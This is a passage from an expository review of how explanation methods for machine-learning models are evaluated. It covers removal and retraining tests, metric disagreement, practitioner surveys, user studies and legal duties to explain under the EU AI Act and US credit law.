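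The difference comes from where each test starts. Deletion begins with a real photograph, and a good ranking lowers the output within the first few steps, so the strange images at the end add little to the area under the curve. Insertion begins with a blank or noisy image and gives the best score to the method that most quickly turns it into something the network recognises. The rankings of methods may agree across fill-ins because they all measure this ability, which is related to faithfulness but differs from identifying what the network used in the complete photograph.

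Picard and colleagues argue that a good fill-in should remove information and keep the image normal for the network. Among the existing fill-ins, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Even an image made up only of fill-in values often led the network to predict a class with confidence, so the fill-in was not neutral. (The same reaction to masks distorts LIME and SHAP explanations.)

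Using an image generator to fill in the removed region does not solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow and the test removes it, but the generator uses the rest of the image to fill the region with more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

Their own fill-in is an image optimised until the network's second-to-last layer outputs only zeros. It gave a better balance between removing information and keeping images normal. However, each network needs its own fill-in image, which makes scores harder to compare between networks, and the optimisation may not find the best image.

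Another proposed solution is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. Blücher and colleagues found that this gave consistent rankings, but when Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 fill-ins, the rankings still changed. Picard and colleagues suggest that the earlier study lacked fill-ins that remove a lot of information.

### Retraining after removal

Deleting pixels may lower a network's accuracy because information is lost or merely because the altered images look strange. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019 to separate these causes. The researcher uses the explanation to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones, and trains a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network is trained on altered images, the altered test images are no longer off-distribution.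 If its accuracy is much lower than that of a network retrained after random removal, the ranking found useful information.

The drawback of ROAR is that it tests a retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining. In the earlier example, the lender's data contains the same salary in two columns, and its model uses only column 1. A faithful explanation ranks column 1 first and column 2 last. But when the researcher removes column 1 and retrains the model, it learns to use column 2 and is as accurate as before. ROAR would then give the faithful explanation the same result as one that ranked an irrelevant feature first.

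The opposite mistake is also possible, since removing features that the original model ignored can still lower a new model's accuracy. In images, the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. If a heat map closely follows the outline of a bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Comparing 15 methods at five removal levels, with five random seeds each, means training 375 new networks. ROAR is best suited to finding which features carry information that models of this kind can't get from other features. This tells us more about the data than about one deployed model.

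### Training an explainer to get a high score

Developers can also build an explainer that aims directly at a good score. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with a method called Ra-NEM, which adds a second network to the one that needs explaining. The second network reads the first one's internal signals and outputs a ranking $a$ of the pixels. During training, they pick a random number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, fill in the rest and adjust the second network to raise

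$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\,p_c(\text{the top } k \text{ pixels of } x \text{ under } a,\ \text{the rest filled in})\,\big]$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the class that the original network predicted for the full image. Each $k$ corresponds to one point on the insertion curve, so the average over all values of $k$ is the area under it. (Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation.)

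One test compared Ra-NEM, an explanation method trained on 10,000 photographs, with eight other methods on 1,000 different photographs, using four image classifiers. Each method's score was the area under its insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve. Ra-NEM had the highest average score, at 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It also took about 0.004 seconds per explanation, while RISE took nearly 13 seconds.

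These results show that the optimisation works on new images. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the other methods were not trained to maximise this score. To check that the result did not depend on the fill-in, Møller and colleagues varied it for one of the networks, ConvNeXt:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
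| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in each column, but Ra-NEM's training used noise, zeros and blur. Its lead over RISE also shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. A better check would be a fill-in not used in Ra-NEM's training, such as shuffled pixels or the network-specific image of Picard and colleagues.

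The other supporting tests are not fully independent either. One measured how much of an image the researchers had to delete before the predicted class changed. On ResNet50, this took 16.8% of the pixels with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24.2% with RISE's. But this test also replaced the deleted pixels with zeros.

Ra-NEM also passed the weight randomization test, with a rank correlation of only 0.051 between the original and randomized maps. Møller and colleagues conclude that its explanations depend on how the model works. But the second network had learned to use the trained network's signals. Randomizing the weights scrambles those signals, so the second network's output would almost certainly change even if its rankings had never been faithful.

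Combining insertion and deletion adds less than it seems to. The usual deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, but the paper's formula removes the lowest-ranked first, which is the insertion curve read backwards. With the same fill-in, the areas under the two curves would carry identical information, as the paper points out. Under the usual definition, they can differ. For example, if either of two pixels is enough for the prediction, restoring one brings the output back, but deleting one changes nothing.

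This score measures which pixels preserve a prediction on their own, so a developer who only wants to know that has good reason to optimise it. More care is needed in using it to judge what the model used in the complete image. Some small sets of pixels may produce the right class on a blank background but matter little in the full photograph, and training on the score could favour them. Møller and colleagues did not show that Ra-NEM selects such pixels, and its maps followed the objects in the example images closely. Training on the score also does not guarantee the top result, since Ra-NEM came only fifth on one network, VGG16. Planted shortcuts or networks with known answers would provide a more independent test.

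### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the features. Infidelity, the squared-error measure of faithfulness that Yeh and colleagues proposed, also uses the sizes of the attributions. As with deletion, which method scores better can depend on how the features are altered. In the multiplication example $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$, when both features fall from 1 to 0, the squared error is 0 for SHAP and 1 for the gradient. When both fall only to 0.9, it is 0.0081 for SHAP and 0.0001 for the gradient.

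A paper that reports only "low infidelity" therefore omits the most important part of the result. Infidelity also depends on the units of the model's output. If the outputs and their attributions both double, infidelity quadruples, although the explanation is as good as before.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed infidelity and max-sensitivity, which is Yeh and colleagues' measure of stability, while they randomized two networks from the top down. These are the averages over ten inputs for the full version of Integrated Gradients:

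| Randomized layers | Infidelity, Inception (images) | Max-sensitivity, Inception | Infidelity, BERT (text) | Max-sensitivity, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 0.29 | practically 0 | 0.33 |
| Output layer | 0.06 | 0.29 | practically 0 | 0.31 |
| All, or nearly all for BERT | 1,360,343 | 0.32 | practically 0 | 0.28 |

They take the rise in infidelity for Inception to mean that its explanations have become less trustworthy, and the low values for BERT to mean that its explanations remain trustworthy. Their choice of alteration suggests a narrower reading. For the full version of Integrated Gradients, the only alteration was replacing the input with the baseline. Completeness guarantees that exact Integrated Gradients perfectly predicts the resulting change in output, whether the network is trained or random. Any infidelity therefore comes from the software's approximation of the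 integral, which is harder for a jagged function with large outputs.

This would also explain why infidelity fell when they replaced the network's ReLU units with a smoother alternative. Taking more steps along the path from the baseline should have a similar effect without changing the network. Low infidelity here means that the software computed the sum accurately, not that the individual attributions are useful.

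The BERT results show that explanations can score well even when the model has learned nothing. This is appropriate, because an explanation can faithfully describe a random network. But it means a developer cannot use these measures to find out whether a model has learned anything sensible.

The max-sensitivity values are probably too low. Kokhlikyan and colleagues took the largest change in the explanation among five randomly altered copies of each input. An image has too many pixels for five random tries to find the worst case, and a deliberate attack would probably produce much larger changes.

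### Toolkits and disagreement between metrics

Software toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI make it easy to run many such tests at once. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) describe Quantus as one of the most comprehensive, with over 30 metrics. Nauta and colleagues had grouped existing metrics under 12 desirable properties, such as correctness, continuity and compactness. In a comparison of toolkits, Quantus covered six of these properties, more than any other toolkit. Some of the remaining properties depend on the application or on the explanation's readers, so software alone can't measure them.

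Toolkits give researchers a shared version of each test, which saves work and makes results easier to compare. They also make it easier to choose favourable results. Suppose five explanation methods are equally good, and each of 30 independent metrics ranks one of them first at random. The chance that a given method wins on at least one metric is $1 - 0.8^{30}$, or 99.9%. Real metrics are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer who reports two or three wins out of 30 has not shown much. Choosing the metrics before seeing the results would prevent this kind of selection.

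Metrics often disagree. Tomsett and colleagues tested measures of faithfulness and found them statistically unreliable and inconsistent with one another. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

Schiller and colleagues applied checks based on Tomsett's work to eight metrics for uncertainty attributions, which show which features make a model unsure of its prediction. To compute these attributions, they randomly switch off parts of a network many times, explain each version's prediction, and take the variance of each feature's attribution. They used datasets of wines, with 11 features, and handwritten digits, with 100 test examples in each of five rounds. The results are only indirect evidence about explanations of predictions, though several of the metrics come from research on such explanations.

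One test of a metric is whether it ranks the explanation methods in the same order from one example to the next. On the wine data, one metric had an average rank correlation of 0.862 between examples. For relative input stability, which compares the change in an explanation with the change in the input, the correlation was only 0.136. With a value that low, knowing which method scores best on one wine barely helps predict which will score best on the next. An average over examples can still be informative, but it needs a large sample and a confidence interval.

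They also tested whether the same examples score as hard on a metric across different explanation methods. Feature flipping, a removal test, had a high rank correlation of 0.821 on the wine data but very low agreement on the digits. A metric that is reliable on one dataset may therefore not be reliable on another.

Two measures of the same property can give opposite results. Schiller and colleagues tested repeatability by computing each explanation several times and comparing the results using cosine similarity and rank correlation. For SHAP on the wine data, the average cosine similarity was 0.964, close to a perfect 1, but the average rank correlation was 0.005. This is probably because SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly over the 11 features. Its complexity score was 2.378, and the maximum for 11 features is $\ln 11 \approx 2.398$. Two nearly even lists of positive numbers always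 have a high cosine similarity, even when the order of the features is random. A researcher who reported only the cosine similarity would call these explanations repeatable, although the top feature could be different every time.

Two metrics meant to measure whether uncertainty in the model reaches the explanation also had almost no correlation with each other. One checks whether a feature moves up the ranking after the researchers give it an extreme value. The other compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network. A high score on one is therefore no reason to expect a high score on the other, and averaging them into an overall score would hide the disagreement. The low correlation doesn't show which metric is wrong, and both may be valid measures of different things.

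A researcher can reduce these problems by matching the test to the intended use. If they want to know what happens when a pixel goes black, deletion with black pixels is the right test, and its dependence on the fill-in is not a defect. When no single alteration is the natural choice, they can test several to see how much the ranking of methods depends on the alteration used.

| Test | What failing shows | What passing does not show | Known weakness |
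|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomization | The map reveals little about what training changed, at least for this network and these images | That the map is correct; random noise passes | Results depend on the task, the network, the treatment of signs and the similarity measure; lower layers and skip connections can keep a faithful map similar |
| Label randomization | The map does not distinguish learning from memorising on these images | That the map shows what the model relies on | Both networks may have to use the same object |
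| Deletion and insertion | Other features have more effect on the output when this fill-in replaces or surrounds them | That the model uses the top features in the same way in a complete input | Deletion rankings change with the fill-in; most of the insertion score comes from off-distribution images |
| Retraining after removal (ROAR) | New models can do without the top features | That the original model used those features | A faithful explanation fails if another feature carries the same information; many networks to train |
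| Infidelity | The attributions are bad at predicting the effect of the chosen alterations | That they can predict the effect of other alterations | The choice of alteration can decide the winner; values depend on the scale of the output |
| Max-sensitivity | The explanation changes a lot between nearly identical inputs, perhaps because the model does | That the explanation is faithful; a constant one gets a perfect score | A few random alterations can miss the worst case; noise in the explainer raises the value |

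## Surveys and evidence from practice

Few practitioners seem to use tests like these to decide which explanation to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues asked people who use explanation methods at work what they do when two methods conflict (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Of the fourteen who had encountered this problem, only two proposed checking the explanations with a metric such as fidelity.

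### When methods disagree

The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, because LIME coefficients and SHAP values are in different units. They objected when the methods gave different top features (21 people), different signs (19) or a different order (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

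Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, four of which look only at the top $k$ features. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision and $k$ is 4:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
| 2 | debt (−) | debt (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | savings (+) |
| 4 | savings (+) | job (+) |

Three of the four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Income and debt have the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.5. Income and savings have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only income matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

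The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. One table describes 4,937 criminal defendants using seven features, and the models predict the risk level that a commercial program called COMPAS assigned to each defendant. The researchers drew enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, and for this table they computed the Shapley values exactly, so variation between runs of the same method explains little of the disagreement.

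For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but much of it would occur by chance. Two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and two random lists share 3.6 on average, which gives a feature agreement of 0.71. Random lists would have a rank agreement of only 0.14. On the news articles, which average about 44 words, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 for random lists.

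On the photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended heavily on the choice of features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of each image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient and gradient times input disagreed strongly. This is expected because multiplying the gradient by a feature's value can change the ranking of features without making either ranking wrong. The disagreement appeared even for logistic regression, a simple model on which gradient methods are unlikely to make errors.

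Sarpong and Commey object to much of the research on disagreement because methods that compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. They regard a conflict as informative only if the methods share a baseline, a way of filling in missing features and the other settings that define the calculation. They recommend checking that two explanations explain the same output and use the same features before comparing them. The objection is correct, and it means that the disagreement rates are not error rates. It is less helpful to a data scientist who has two bar charts that look alike but show different quantities.

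More recent work has measured disagreement on other data but has not repeated the original experiment. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared overall SHAP and LIME rankings for credit risk. The two top-ten lists shared eight features. The rank correlation reported for those eight implies that the methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 possible pairs, which could be due to chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked 11th under SHAP. According to the paper, averaging the two rankings would not produce a consensus, because the result would depend on how the analyst rescaled the scores.

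*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, found that LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP (the fast method for decision trees) sometimes differed even on the direction of a feature's effect. It treats disagreement as a reason to investigate and agreement as a sign that an explanation is robust. Investigating disagreement is sound advice, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP both compute Shapley values and ought to agree. Methods can also mislead in the same way. In the cat and dog experiment, all five methods highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

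### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they said they would rely on Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and on gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

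Of these reasons, only intuition depends on what the explanations contain, and it is a poor guide for finding faults. If a model relies on a hospital tag, the correct explanation will look wrong. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who preferred the more sensible-looking chart could have missed this sign.

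The study also asked how people handled disagreement in their everyday work. Of the 14 who had encountered it, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five had no way of resolving it. The paper reports these two groups together as 86% of responses, which is only 12 of 14 people. This was not a random sample of practitioners, and even if it had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 96%.

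### Tests with people

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it, which only a test with people can establish. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. In 253 of them, the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read these and found that 128 had tested their explanations on people, or 0.7% of the total. (A news page from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number as 126.)

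The true share is almost certainly higher. The printed search terms do not include "user study", the phrase that Krishna and colleagues use in their own abstract, so the search would have missed that paper's experiments with practitioners. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. However, they also cite Nauta and colleagues, who surveyed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had evaluated with users. That is still low for a field that aims to help people understand models.

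Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that was obviously flawed. Others recruited students to judge explanations intended for doctors or pilots.

For safety, the most important question is whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. Paterakis and colleagues describe a 2021 study of over 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong. They also cite a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well a system performed. Krishna and colleagues cite a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that models that are supposed to be easy to interpret can make people worse at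 detecting and correcting errors.

Accepting more of a model's answers can still improve decisions overall. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a person accepts 68 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones and reverses the rest, so 78 of the final decisions are correct. With explanations, the person accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones and again reverses the rest, so 82 are correct.

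| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 82 |
| Model errors caught | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

A researcher would report a benefit if they measured accuracy, but harm if they counted the errors caught. This may partly explain why a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues found that user studies often gave inconsistent results for trust, understanding and task performance.

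The 200-person debugging study did find a benefit, but participants rejected the faulty model only if they used TCAV and received the kind of warning that users of a deployed system seldom get.

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six explanations that differed in how much they left out and in whether they contrasted the decision with an alternative. Contrastive explanations, which researchers often recommend as the most natural for people, were not generally the most preferred or best understood, and the results varied with the person and the situation. The study examined preference and understanding, so it does not establish which style of explanation helps people catch errors.

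### Wrong explanations and misread ones

If someone draws a false conclusion from an explanation, the explanation may be wrong or the reader may have misread it. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, sort failures on this basis. The examples in the table apply their categories to a lender:

| Source of the failure | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Misleading | The explainer gives debt as the reason, but the model relied on age |
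| System | Contradictory | Two methods, or two runs of one method, give different main reasons |
| Reader | Mismatch | The applicant wants to know what to change and gets a list of scores |
| Reader | Counterintuitive | A loan officer dismisses a correct explanation because it conflicts with experience |
| Reader | Biased inference | The applicant finds a long explanation more convincing because it is long |

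Unstable explanations and explanations of the wrong kind need different remedies. A larger sample can make an explanation vary less from run to run, but it doesn't help an applicant who received the wrong kind of explanation. Bove and colleagues describe a design workshop where many doctors said they would rather have alternative hypotheses than the feature attributions in their diagnosis tool, so more accurate attributions would not have given them what they wanted.

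Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, since developers can do that without recruiting users. This is sensible, but the tests available to developers often conflict. The typology is also too generous in classifying methods with an exact formula, such as the gradient, as faithful by design, even when the reader's question is about larger changes to the input. It classifies any explanation of an incorrect prediction as "misleading", although a faithful explanation of a mistake is often what an engineer needs to find its cause.

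Bove and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures can be useful. A counterintuitive explanation may reveal a real fault in the model. Different explanations can also complement each other. In an earlier study by Bove and others, people understood a model better when they saw counterfactuals together with overall feature attributions.

Liu and colleagues misread Shapley values in their study of lung cancer trials. They used a program called Trial Pathfinder to simulate completed trials from patients' health records under different entry rules, to see how each rule affected the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment in clinical trials* explains that they gave each rule a Shapley value for its effect on this ratio. As Bilodeau and colleagues point out, Liu and colleagues wrote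 that rules with values close to zero "had no effect" on the hazard ratio, although opposite effects can cancel in a Shapley value.

The Shapley values here describe trial rules rather than the features of a trained model, but the misreading is the same. The mistake may have done little harm, because Liu and colleagues also simulated trials with relaxed rules. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the number of eligible patients doubled and the relative risk fell by 0.05, while the other review describes a rise of the same size. Such a simulation is much better evidence about a change in the rules than a list of Shapley values, though it tests the relaxed rules together rather than one by one.

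### Legal duties to explain

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and lending. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not prescribe a method such as SHAP.

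It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. On a plain reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026.

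Two other provisions weaken the right to an explanation. The rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that its system does not count as high-risk yet. If a system was on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that keeps its current scoring system unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Regulators and courts could still interpret these provisions differently.

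The delay also postpones Article 13, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give their customers enough information to use the systems properly. Until it applies, a bank may have to explain a decision without being entitled to this information from its supplier. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that suppliers meet the Article 13 duty with a document that describes the explanation method.

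Rejected applicants in Europe also have rights under data protection law. The same paper cites a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and concludes that the right of access to personal data requires some form of explanation.

Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations could satisfy Article 86. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores methods on properties such as faithfulness and robustness, and lists SHAP among the candidates for this article. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods for explaining single decisions could be appropriate under the Act. The first paper ranks methods against one another, so a method can score well without being good enough to satisfy the article. Günther and colleagues, however, ask whether an explanation reveals how the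 model behaves on other inputs, which Article 86 does not clearly require. The article covers the main elements of one decision. An applicant who wants to contest a decision may need to know both its main elements and how the model behaves on other inputs.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring to argue that explanation methods are inadequate. It calls for "justifiable AI", which would supply the reasons and evidence that support a decision. A SHAP value can correctly show how much a postcode lowered a credit score without giving any reason why postcodes should count.

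American law is more specific about what a lender must provide. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applicants who are refused credit are entitled to the specific principal reasons, and those reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. SHAP can produce a different short list of main reasons from one run to the next. In 2022 guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, described post-hoc explanations as approximations. It said that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, and that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

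### Errors in deployed systems

It is hard to prove that a deployed system gave someone a wrong explanation. An investigator needs the exact version of the model, the data it received, the explainer's settings and baseline, and an independent way to find out what the model relied on. A rejected loan applicant has none of these, and the lender, which has most of them, has little reason to look for such errors or publish any it finds.

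Of the evidence here, the interviews by Krishna and colleagues come closest to showing what happens inside companies. They show that conflicting explanations are common at work, but not that any particular explanation is wrong, because two conflicting explanations can both be correct.

Complaints are not a reliable sign of wrong explanations either. People will seldom complain about a wrong explanation that sounds plausible, such as "income too low", but may complain about a correct one that surprises them. Suppose a lender sends 10,000 explanations and 5% are wrong. Even if 4% of the people who receive wrong explanations complain, compared with 1% of those who receive correct ones, the lender will get 20 complaints about wrong explanations and 95 about correct ones.

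Lenders could make errors easier to find by storing the model version, inputs, baseline and random seed with every explanation, and letting an outside auditor rerun a random sample. This would reveal explanations that change between runs or describe the wrong calculation. It would not reveal whether applicants had misread a correct explanation, so someone would also have to ask them what they thought it meant.
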